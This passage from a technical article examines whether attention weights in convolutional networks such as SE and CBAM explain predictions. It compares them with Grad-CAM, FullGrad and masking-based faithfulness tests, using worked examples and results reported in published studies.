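A difference between the two networks' maps would not show that the attention weights caused it. The networks were trained separately, so all their filters differ, and two plain networks with different random starting weights would also produce different maps. Woo and colleagues report no measurement of how much of the objects the maps cover, and a few chosen images can't separate the module's effect from this ordinary variation. The accuracies reported by Fein-Ashley and colleagues give an idea of how large the variation is. In three runs, their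 plain network scored between 97.10 and 97.45 per cent on 2,425 test images. CBAM raised the average by 0.40 points, or about ten images, and ECA by 0.04 points, or about one.

The comparison also can't show that a network has become more explainable. If the plain ResNet-18 used the background, its map was as faithful as the one that highlighted snow behind the husky.

A map that looks better doesn't always come with higher accuracy either. In *CNNtention*, Kapila, Glattki and Rathi (2024) added CBAM to a 20-layer ResNet and describe its Grad-CAM maps as sharper than those of the plain network. The network with CBAM was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs (91.32 against 90.96 per cent) but less accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST (98.00 against 98.52 per cent). They included MNIST because its simpler images make the maps easier to judge, but they had tuned the training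 settings only on CIFAR-10, which may explain the lower accuracy on MNIST.

A more informative comparison would train both networks several times and measure the maps on a large random sample of images. It would also replace the trained CBAM network's attention weights with their averages over the dataset and recompute the Grad-CAM maps. If the maps stayed the same, the advantage over the plain network would have to come from the filters learned alongside the module, not from the weights the module computes for each image.

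## Do larger attention weights mark more important features?

A channel with a larger attention weight can contribute less to a class score than one with a smaller weight. Some papers, including applied ones such as *Hyperspectral Imaging-Based Grain Quality Assessment With Limited Labelled Data* (2024), nevertheless interpret attention weights as the importance of each channel.

### The case for reading weights as importance

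The network multiplies each channel by its attention weight, so later layers receive nothing from a channel whose weight is zero. If two channels are alike in every other way, the one with the larger weight has more effect on the output. A Grad-CAM map does not affect the prediction.

Training offers some support too, because each step adjusts an attention weight using something like the channel's contribution, as the previous section showed.

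But both arguments describe what a weight does when everything else stays the same. In a trained network, channels differ in much more than their attention weights.

### A larger weight with a smaller contribution

In the two-channel network from the explanation of CAM, an attention module might give the channels weights of 0.8 and 0.6. If global average pooling and one linear layer follow the module, channel $k$ contributes $s_k F_k w_k^c$ to the score of class $c$.

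| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $s_k$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean activation before the module $F_k$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output weight for class A | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution to class A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Output weight for class B | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution to class B | 1.6 | −0.3 |

Channel 1 has the larger attention weight, but channel 2 contributes more to the score of class A. Channel 2 lowers the score of class B, but its attention weight is still 0.6.

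The size of the activations matters as much as the attention weights. A channel with an attention weight of 0.99 contributes nothing to the network's output for an image in which it is inactive. Researchers studying attention in language models have met the same problem, and *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a technique that accounts for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

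SE weights can also be misleading because an SE block receives only each channel's mean activation, which may not reflect how active the channel is. *UCP* (2020), which uses SE weights to decide which channels to delete from a network, points out that positive and negative activations cancel in the average. A channel with strong activations of both signs can therefore have a mean near zero.

### Halving a weight without changing the output

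Because later layers can compensate for the size of an attention weight, they can also change which channel has the largest one. Suppose that we halve the weight of channel 1 from 0.8 to 0.4 and double its output weights, from 1 to 2 for class A and from 2 to 4 for class B. Its contributions stay the same:

$$0.4 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.4 \times 1 \times 4 = 1.6.$$

Channel 2 now has the larger attention weight, but both class scores and the ranking of the channels by contribution are unchanged. The same exchange works if the next layer is convolutional, because its filters also multiply each input channel by separate weights. The filters before the module can also compensate by producing activations twice as large.

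This argument applies to a given input. To preserve the predictions for every image, the module would have to halve the channel's weight every time, which an SE block generally can't do exactly because its weights come from a sigmoid. Even so, the training loss doesn't fix the scale of a channel's attention weight, so two training runs could learn different weights for the same channel and compensate in the neighbouring layers.

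Multiplying a channel's weights by a constant factor doesn't change their ratios between images. If a channel has a weight of 0.8 for one photograph and 0.4 for another, halving both gives 0.4 and 0.2, and the first is still twice the second. Comparing the same channel across images is therefore safer than comparing different channels within one image.

### Skip connections

A ResNet block adds its unweighted input to its output (a skip connection), so even a zero weight doesn't remove a channel. Suppose that in the example this input has means of 0.2 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2. Channel 2 then contributes $(1 + 0.6 \times 0.5) \times 3 = 3.9$ to the score of class A. Setting its attention weight to zero would remove only 0.9 of this.

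Some designers prevent a weight of zero from removing activations. *SAUNet* (Sun, Darbehani and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that outlines the chambers of the heart in MRI scans. The network adds 1 to every location weight before multiplying, so the multipliers range from 1 to 2 and a weight of zero leaves the activations unchanged. Sun and colleagues present their maps of location weights as a way to interpret the network, but write that SE modules offer no obvious way to do this.

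### How the weights change with depth and class

Hu and colleagues compared average attention weights for goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs, using 50 channels from the last SE block of each stage of the network. The averages were similar across classes in early blocks and differed in later ones. They attribute this to the classes sharing important channels early on and relying on different patterns later. The weights also varied between images of the same class, particularly in later blocks, so a class average can hide much of what the module does for a single image.

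The last stage does not follow this trend. Most weights in the second-to-last block were close to 1, as reported in the previous section. In the final block, the pattern was similar for all classes apart from a modest change in scale. Hu and colleagues note that the classifier could adjust for this change, which is the rescaling argument applied to a trained network.

The final block comes just before pooling and the linear layer, where a channel's contribution depends directly on the class. Yet the attention weights in this block differ little between classes. When most attention weights are nearly equal, their ranking depends on tiny differences, and the activations and output weights largely determine each channel's contribution.

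A change in the weights with depth may also reflect how the layers connect. *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation* (2025) examines SE weights in a U-Net. This network outlines objects by shrinking and then enlarging its feature maps, with skip connections between the two halves. In the shrinking half, the weights varied in more independent ways with each layer. This regular increase disappeared when the researchers removed the skip connections.

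### Comparing attention weights with FullGrad

In *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, Ye, He and colleagues (2021) tested the usual interpretation that larger attention weights mark more important features. They trained a network with an SE module and recorded its attention weights for 10,000 test images. They then measured the importance of the same features with FullGrad and SmoothFullGrad. FullGrad combines gradients for the input with gradients for the bias terms throughout the network, and SmoothFullGrad averages FullGrad results over noisy copies of an image.

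For most images, the Kendall rank correlation between weights and importance was about 0.05, and the cosine similarity was above 0.7. Both results can hold because the two metrics measure different things.

Kendall's correlation is the share of all channel pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.05 means that the lists agree on 52.5 per cent of pairs, while two unrelated lists would agree on about 50 per cent.

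Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists as vectors:

$$\cos(s, v) = \frac{\sum_k s_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}.$$

When all values are positive, every product in the cosine similarity is positive, so the similarity can be high even when the rankings disagree. For example, attention weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and importance values of 1, 2 and 3 are in opposite orders, so their Kendall correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.88. Two long lists of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. SE weights are always positive, and FullGrad maps normally use absolute values, so a similarity above 0.7 is not evidence that the weights track importance.

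The rank correlation is more informative, but it is hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues don't name the dataset, network or SE layer they used for this test. (MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they use in other experiments, each have 10,000 test images.) The layer matters because if an SE block's weights are all close to 1, that alone could produce a low correlation.

### Why FullGrad can't settle the question

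FullGrad is a post-hoc attribution method whose faithfulness also needs testing, so a low correlation could come from errors in FullGrad as well as from attention weights that don't measure importance. Even a perfect measure of contribution would disagree with the weights in the two-channel example, because it would also account for the activations and the later layers.

SE blocks create a further difficulty for any gradient method because they multiply activations by attention weights that depend on those same activations. An ordinary gradient includes the resulting changes in the weights, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) treats the weights as constants when it traces relevance back through an SE layer.

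Holding the attention weights constant can reverse a result. In the previous section's SE block, the weights for the example image were 0.73 and 0.27. If they stay constant, raising the mean of channel 2 lowers the score of class B at a rate of 0.27. If they can change, the score rises at a rate of 0.22, because a more active channel 2 increases the weight of channel 1, which supports class B. Both calculations are correct, but only the second includes channel 2's effect on the weights.

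### Does multiplication itself improve accuracy?

If the weights don't rank channels by importance, attention modules must improve accuracy for some other reason. Ye and colleagues propose that the benefit comes from multiplying activations by weights that depend on those same activations. An ordinary network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs as long as no ReLU switches on or off. With an attention module, the multiplication makes the output nonlinear even then. They argue that this reduces overfitting by making the network's output vary more smoothly around real images.

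To test this, they trained small networks with three convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attention module | 98.61 | 79.57 |
| SE modules | 99.03 | 80.40 |
| SE modules without their internal ReLU | 99.06 | 80.12 |
| SE modules that add the weights instead of multiplying | 98.69 | 79.66 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the modules added their weights to the activations. The networks with ordinary SE modules were also less sensitive to small changes in the image. On CIFAR-10, one measure of sensitivity fell from 17,347 to 12,408.

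Ye and colleagues then tried mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup raised the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80.34 per cent but hardly changed the SE network's. They conclude that SE modules and mixup help in a similar way. However, their text and table give different figures for the SE networks. They also replaced the additions in a ResNet's skip connections with multiplications, and accuracy rose by 0.05 to 0.57 points on four datasets. Networks with more than seven such blocks were difficult to train because their gradients exploded.

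The evidence for this account is limited. The main experiments use very small networks, the differences are mostly below one point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Hu and colleagues' results also show that multiplication alone isn't enough to lower the error. When they replaced the sigmoid in the SE blocks of ResNet-50 with a ReLU, the top-1 error was 23.47 per cent, compared with 22.28 with the sigmoid and 23.30 for the plain network. How the module calculates its weights therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the weights rank channels by importance.

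No one seems to have published a replication of the FullGrad comparison, but the U-Net experiments provide related evidence. *Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation* reports no strong evidence that the modules filter out uninformative channels, at least where they improved performance. One variant of the SE block raised the average overlap score for skin lesions from 85.40 to 86.24 but did not strongly suppress most channels. However, the study examined only the distribution of the weights and did not separately measure each channel's importance.

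### Using attention weights to delete channels

The best evidence that larger attention weights mark more important features comes from pruning, which deletes channels to make a network smaller and faster. In *PCAS*, Yamamoto and Maeno (2018) inserted attention modules before the layers of a trained network and trained only the modules. They averaged each channel's attention weight over the training images, deleted the channels with the lowest averages, then removed the modules and fine-tuned the smaller network.

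Deleting about half the channels of a ResNet-50 cut its parameters from 25.56 to 12.47 million but lowered its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only from 72.72 to 72.68 per cent. Deleting 65 per cent of the channels lowered accuracy to 70.25 per cent. The average attention weights evidently helped to identify channels that the network could do without.

Unlike the weights of an ordinary SE block, these come from a softmax, so a larger weight for one channel leaves less for the rest, and they are trained with the other layers frozen. Those layers can't adjust to compensate for a small weight, so the rescaling argument applies much less. When Yamamoto and Maeno used SE modules instead, pruning worked less well. They explain that if a network is already well trained, sigmoid weights close to 1 for every channel give the best accuracy, so the weights differ too little to rank the channels well. Pruning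 also worked less well when they trained the softmax modules together with the rest of the network.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2020) likewise claim in *Channel Pruning Guided by Spatial and Channel Attention for DNNs* that SE weights can't fully reflect a channel's importance. They use the claim to motivate their own module, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

Pruning results don't measure importance alone, because fine-tuning can repair much of the damage. Yamamoto and Maeno's ResNet-50 reached 72.94 per cent accuracy after losing 45 per cent of its channels, slightly higher than before, which suggests that the extra training helped. They compare their method with other pruning methods but not with deleting channels at random. An average over the training set also can't show which channels mattered for one image. Yamamoto and Maeno found channels that had low weights only for particular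 classes, and their method tends to keep these.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Language researchers have argued about attention weights since 2019. The models they mainly discuss use a softmax to give each word a weight, then average the words' vectors with these weights, much as Jetley and colleagues' module does with locations. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace questioned whether such weights explain predictions.

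*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises experiments by Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They found no consistent correlation. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but produced a similar output, finding many such alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats the weights as independent of the part of the model that computes them. They also argued that attention weights need only provide one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make the first one wrong. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this position for legal texts and supports it by checking how predictions change without the sentences that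 have the highest attention scores.

The correlation argument also applies to convolutional networks, but it has the same weakness as the FullGrad comparison, because gradients and word removal aren't ground truth either.

Different attention weights can also produce the same scores in convolutional networks, even if no other layer changes. If the example had a third channel, with a mean of 1, output weights of 2.5 for class A and 1.5 for class B, and an attention weight of 0.3, the scores would be 2.45 and 1.75. Changing the three attention weights from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 would leave both scores the same, but channel 3 would go from having the smallest weight to having the largest. Such alternatives usually exist when a layer has more channels than there are classes.

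This example also supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. The contributions change when the weights do, and channel 3's contribution to class A doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. If alternative weights disqualified attention as an explanation, they would disqualify contributions too, even though contributions describe each calculation exactly. The rescaling argument is a stronger objection to attention weights, because rescaling changes their order while every contribution stays the same.

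The objection about detached weights also applies here. In the last blocks of ResNet-50, an SE module calculates 2,048 weights from only 128 intermediate numbers, so it can't produce most of the combinations that a free search might find. A fair search would have to change the module's parameters and check the predictions on many images.

In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) treat attention weights as evidence about the model, and the claim that a larger weight means a more important input as an interpretation of that evidence. They write that research has disproved this interpretation. That is too strong as a general statement, since *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites studies in which attention weights provided robust explanations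 in certain cases. The distinction is still useful, because the weights can exactly record one step in a calculation without correctly ranking the importance of its inputs.

The same 2021 paper describes a partial remedy. Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined each attention weight with its gradient predicted the effect of removal better than the weights alone. For channels, multiplying an attention weight by its gradient gives the channel's exact contribution when only pooling and a linear layer follow the module. In the original two-channel example, the gradients of the class A score with respect to the attention weights are 1 and 1.5. Multiplying them by the weights, 0.8 and 0.6, gives the contributions of 0.8 and 0.9.

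*Order in the Court* summarises an argument by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist. Their question is even harder to answer for convolutional networks with sigmoid attention weights, because these weights are always positive and aren't tied to a class, whereas a single backward pass gives signed values for a chosen class. Attention weights are still the right thing to examine to find out what the module itself does, such as whether it suppresses a channel in some images but not in others.

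## Which maps are more faithful when the two approaches are tested side by side?

Which maps are more faithful depends on the test. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) tested post-hoc maps against those of attention models. The attention models mostly scored better when the tests hid the highlighted parts of an image, while the post-hoc methods mostly scored better when the tests showed the network only those parts. Neither result settles the question, partly because the maps came from different networks.

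All these tests need a value for every location, so they can score a Grad-CAM map or CBAM's location weights, but not the channel weights of an SE block.

### How the masking tests work

The masking tests here record the network's output for the class it first predicted, usually as a probability after softmax. The deletion test hides one cell of the map after another, starting with the highest value. If $c_0$ is the output for the whole image and $c_k$ the output after hiding $k$ of the $n$ cells, the area under the deletion curve is

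$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}.$$

A small area means the output fell early, as it should if the map ranks the most important cells first. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the cells in the same order, so a large area is better.

Suppose that a map has four cells and that the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9. Hiding the cells in the map's order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion area is

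$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325.$$

A map that ranks the same cells in reverse might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and an area of 0.70. Gomez and colleagues first divide each curve by its highest value, which changes an area of 0.325 to 0.36.

The area depends only on the order of the cells, while the deletion correlation also uses their values in the map. It is the linear correlation between each cell's value and the fall in output when that cell is deleted. In the example, the falls are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A map with values of 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 has a correlation of almost 1. One with values of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has the same deletion area, but a correlation of only 0.84. The insertion correlation is calculated in the same way, using the rises in output as the cells are restored.

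Three other tests alter the image in a single step. They rescale the map to values between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and multiply the two. Write $I$ for the image, $S$ for the rescaled map and $c(\cdot)$ for the output. For one image, the average drop is

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; c(I) - c(S \odot I)\big)}{c(I)},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Researchers average this value over many images, and a low drop is better. The increase in confidence is the share of images for which $c(S \odot I)$ is higher than $c(I)$. The average drop in deletion multiplies the image by $1 - S$ instead, which darkens the highlighted parts, so a large drop is better.

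### Nine maps of embryo images

Gomez and colleagues trained networks to recognise 16 stages of development in microscope images of human embryos, taken from 704 time-lapse videos. They kept half of the videos for testing. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and four attention models built on the same base. Accuracy ranged only from 70.2 to 71.3 per cent, so it can't explain much of the difference in the results below.

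None of the four attention models is an SE network or CBAM, but each computes a map of location weights while it classifies an image:

- B-CNN uses an extra convolutional module to turn the feature maps into an attention map.
- InterByParts learns prototypes of object parts, and its training pushes the probability that each part is present towards 0 or 1.
- BR-NPA computes its attention maps without any parameters of their own.
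- The Attention Branch Network (ABN) also trains its attention module to predict the class.

They computed maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and RISE. The baseline was the plain average of the last feature maps, which ignores the class.

RISE treats the network as a black box. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and records the probability $p_c$ of the class each time. The importance of a pixel is the average of the masks at that pixel, weighted by these probabilities:

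$$R_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c(M_n \odot I)\, M_n(i,j).$$

A pixel scores highly if the probability tended to be high when the pixel was visible. Gomez and colleagues used 4,000 masks, each of which needs its own forward pass.

The table gives averages over 100 random test images. The first three tests hide the highlighted areas and the other four reveal them. The arrows show whether higher or lower scores are better.

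| Map | Deletion area ↓ | Deletion correlation ↑ | Average drop in deletion ↑ | Insertion area ↑ | Insertion correlation ↑ | Average drop ↓ | Increase in confidence ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feature map | 0.134 | −0.174 | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.075 | 0.397 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.116 | −0.101 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.52 |
| RISE | 0.113 | −0.221 | 0.436 | 0.457 | −0.077 | 0.137 | 0.50 |
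| Score-CAM | 0.108 | −0.123 | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.52 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.095 | 0.272 | 0.328 | 0.329 | −0.071 | 0.111 | 0.57 |
| ABN | 0.146 | −0.186 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.136 | 0.591 | 0.12 |
| InterByParts | 0.088 | 0.196 | 0.879 | 0.115 | −0.255 | 0.901 | 0.08 |
| B-CNN | 0.077 | −0.208 | 0.482 | 0.221 | 0.124 | 0.491 | 0.13 |
| BR-NPA | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.887 | 0.261 | −0.146 | 0.910 | 0.04 |

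Gomez and colleagues averaged each method's ranks separately for the hiding tests and the revealing tests. BR-NPA came first on the hiding tests, with an average rank of 1.67 among the nine methods, and InterByParts came second. On the revealing tests, Score-CAM came first with an average rank of 2.75. All five post-hoc maps ranked above all four attention models on these tests, and BR-NPA and InterByParts came last.

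The results are more mixed on individual tests. Every post-hoc map beat every attention model on insertion area, average drop and increase in confidence, but ABN and B-CNN had the two best insertion correlations. Among the hiding tests, only average drop in deletion ranked every method in one group above every method in the other. Ablation-CAM had the best deletion correlation, and ABN had the worst deletion area. Average drop and average drop in deletion ranked 29 of the 36 pairs of methods in opposite orders.

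The table does not include plain Grad-CAM, although Gomez and colleagues describe it. This is a serious gap because Grad-CAM, unlike Grad-CAM++, is exact for the last layer of a standard ResNet-50.

A larger problem is that each attention map describes its own network, while the five post-hoc maps all describe the ordinary ResNet-50. The test results therefore depend on both the quality of the map and how the network responds to masked images. Multiplying the image by BR-NPA's map lowered the output by 91 per cent, and multiplying it by the reverse of that map lowered it by 89 per cent. The map may mark regions the network needs, or this network's output may fall sharply for any altered image. Masking images with a random map for each network would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has no such control.

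Gomez and colleagues also compared the maps of the two winners, BR-NPA and Score-CAM. BR-NPA's maps highlighted the pronuclei, which are visible only during certain early stages, and later the wall of the embryo, while Score-CAM's maps covered the whole embryo. They warn that this doesn't mean BR-NPA's features are more biologically relevant. BR-NPA's maps have 56 by 56 cells and Score-CAM's have 14 by 14, and this difference alone could explain why Score-CAM's maps are blurrier.

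They present their results as a reply to Bastings and Filippova, who argue that post-hoc methods should be more faithful because these methods take the whole computation into account. The reply would be stronger if an attention map had beaten a post-hoc map of the same network.

### Grad-CAM on a network with CBAM

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) did include a random control in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four kinds of network to classify wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. Eight of the nine classes are defect patterns, such as a ring or a scratch.

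Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM for a ResNet18 with CBAM after each of its four stages, a DenseNet121 without attention modules, and Swin-Tiny, a transformer with a spatial grid that shrinks from stage to stage, as in a convolutional network. For ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each image patch influenced the output.

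The table gives deletion areas for one training run of each network on 198 images. Lower values are better. In the first three columns, pixels are replaced with zeros, in the order given by the network's own map, in random order and in the order given by RISE, respectively. In the last column, pixels are blurred instead, in the order given by the network's own map.

| Network and map | Own map, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own map, blur |
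|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

With zeros, Grad-CAM was hardly better than a random order for the CBAM network and slightly worse for DenseNet121. Attention Rollout did much better. The four networks ranked in the same order in all three training runs.

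This seems to contradict the proof that Grad-CAM is exact for the last layer of such networks, but the likely explanation is the maps' low resolution. The wafer maps are only 64 pixels wide, which leaves Swin-Tiny a final grid of 2 by 2 cells, and a standard ResNet18 or DenseNet121 shrinks its input by the same factor. A map with four cells can only rank the quarters of the wafer, and each cell also responds to pixels outside its own quarter. Jia and colleagues saw this pattern in the CBAM network, whose Grad-CAM maps highlighted nearly the same corner for all nine classes. The maps may therefore have divided the class score correctly among the four cells and still been useless for ranking pixels.

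Jia and colleagues instead argue that a method is more faithful when it uses the operations behind a network's decision more directly. As evidence, they applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny and got a deletion area of 0.492, close to random. But the Grad-CAM map was blank in the one example they show, and a blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily. RISE is also evidence against their explanation, because it had the best scores without using anything inside the network.

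RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because both measure how a network's output changes when pixels are set to zero. That advantage didn't carry over to a second dataset, photographs of industrial products, for which the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. On the CBAM network, Grad-CAM did better than RISE, with a deletion area of 0.413 compared with 0.886. Of the four networks' own maps, Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst deletion area, 0.770, although its maps overlapped the defects most.

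Replacing the pixels with a blurred version also changed the ranking on the wafer maps, moving the CBAM network from third to first and ViT-Tiny from first to third. Jia and colleagues suggest that a compact group of defective chips remains recognisable to the network after blurring, so a map that locates the defect precisely still scores low. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the combination of network, method and replacement, not the method alone.

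The audit doesn't show whether Grad-CAM is more faithful than CBAM's weights, because Jia and colleagues didn't run the deletion or insertion test on CBAM's location weights. They did plot these weights for one wafer, and two of the four layers show coarse patterns the size of a quadrant.

### Why the tests produce different rankings

Some of the disagreement would remain even if masking worked perfectly, because revealing a region tests whether it is sufficient for the prediction, while hiding it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a network can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings. The prediction stays the same whether only the beak is shown or only the beak is hidden, so a map that highlights the beak does well on a revealing test and badly on a hiding test. If the network needs both parts, the results reverse.

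The embryo results fit this pattern. Showing the ordinary network only the area Score-CAM highlighted lowered the output by 11 per cent, and hiding that area lowered it by 36 per cent. The area was therefore nearly enough for the prediction, but not essential to it. BR-NPA's network seems to rely heavily on both the area it highlights and the rest of the image, unless the network is just fragile.

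Masking also produces images unlike any in the training data. A black square adds edges and a colour, and the network may react to those instead of to the missing information. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with extreme black values, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order. When they instead excluded the patches from the attention calculation, so that the network received no replacement values, the area was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random order, which shows that the black patches had hidden nearly all of the difference between the two.

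Convolutional networks can't leave out a patch as easily, because their filters need a value at every position. Retraining the network on masked images makes such images familiar to it, but the test then measures the retrained network instead of the original.

The breadth of a map also affects its score. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. Fake-CAM explains nothing, but multiplying an image by it leaves the image almost unchanged, so the average drop is close to zero. The table gives results in per cent for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Breadth is the average value of the map, which Poppi and colleagues call complexity.

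| Network | Map | Breadth | Average drop ↓ | Deletion area ↓ | Insertion area ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 15.65 | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ | 26.33 | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 100.00 | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 22.24 | 32.99 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 43.99 | 12.82 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
| ResNet-50 | Fake-CAM | 100.00 | 0.38 | 38.06 | 38.72 |

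Fake-CAM also raised the network's confidence for more than 45 per cent of the images, compared with 6 per cent for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 24 per cent on ResNet-50. It scores poorly on the deletion test because nearly all its cells are tied, so their order is arbitrary. The insertion test is less reliable, since this arbitrary order scored much better than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ produces broader maps than Grad-CAM and has a lower average drop. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) found the opposite when they tested both methods on 200 photographs of hand signs, using a small network with channel and location attention modules. Their Grad-CAM++ maps covered little more than the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The average drop was 97.40 per cent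 for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71 per cent for Grad-CAM.

In both studies, the method with the broader maps had the lower average drop. Ahmed and Syfullah explain their result by the context that the narrow maps remove, and they conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to their network. The average drop alone wouldn't justify this conclusion. Better evidence comes from the deletion and insertion tests, which ignore the size of the values:

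| Order of pixels | Deletion area ↓ | Insertion area ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Even here breadth may have some influence, since a narrow map leaves most pixels at or near zero and says little about their order.

Ahmed and Syfullah's tests don't support their claim that their Grad-CAM maps are direct evidence of the location module suppressing the background. The researchers didn't score the module's own weights, and they acknowledge that they never measured what the attention modules contribute on their own.

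The breadth of the maps could also explain part of the embryo results. BR-NPA's maps are sharp, so multiplying an image by its map probably darkens most of the image, which makes a high average drop likely whatever the map highlights. But breadth can't explain BR-NPA's success on the hiding tests, because multiplying by the reverse of a narrow map leaves most of the image visible.

### Checking the tests against known answers

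One way to choose between the tests is to apply them to images where the correct map is known. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six kinds of shape had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. Four networks learned to classify the shapes with about 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map.

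They then computed maps with ten post-hoc methods and checked which test scores rose and fell with the maps' similarity to the correct answer. The average drop had the weakest correlation, both in this test and on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds for which researchers can remove one body part at a time and record the effect.

The strongest measure on the shapes was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed themselves. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities, so a value near zero for any one of them pulls the total close to zero:

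$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{breadth}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map that the same method computes after multiplying the image by the first. ROAD, an earlier test, replaces the highest-ranked 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of pixels with blends of their surroundings, which look more natural than black squares. It then does the same with the lowest-ranked pixels. The score is the average difference in output between the two.

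ARCC is modeled on an older measure that Poppi and colleagues built to detect Fake-CAM. The older measure used the average drop where ARCC uses ROAD. Domeniconi and colleagues show that a slightly different fake map still scores well on the older measure. This map has the value 0.5 almost everywhere, so it only dims the image. Its average drop is therefore low, and its breadth is moderate. The map scores low on both ROAD and ARCC. ARCC also depends on the size of a map's values. When the researchers made a Grad-CAM++ map much broader without changing the order of its pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

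These results are a good reason to distrust the average drop, but a weaker reason to prefer ARCC. ARCC gives higher scores to narrow maps, and many of the correct maps in this dataset are small shapes on a large background. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well. The correct maps are also assumptions, since a network may need the background pixels inside the outline to tell an empty circle from a filled one. Domeniconi and colleagues tested no attention modules, so their study doesn't show how well ARCC would work for attention weights.

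### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would take both maps from a single trained network. In a ResNet-50 with CBAM, for example, the last module produces location weights, and Grad-CAM can produce a map on the same grid from that module's output. Any difference in the scores would then come from the maps. Jia and colleagues had networks on which they could have done this, as did Ahmed and Syfullah.

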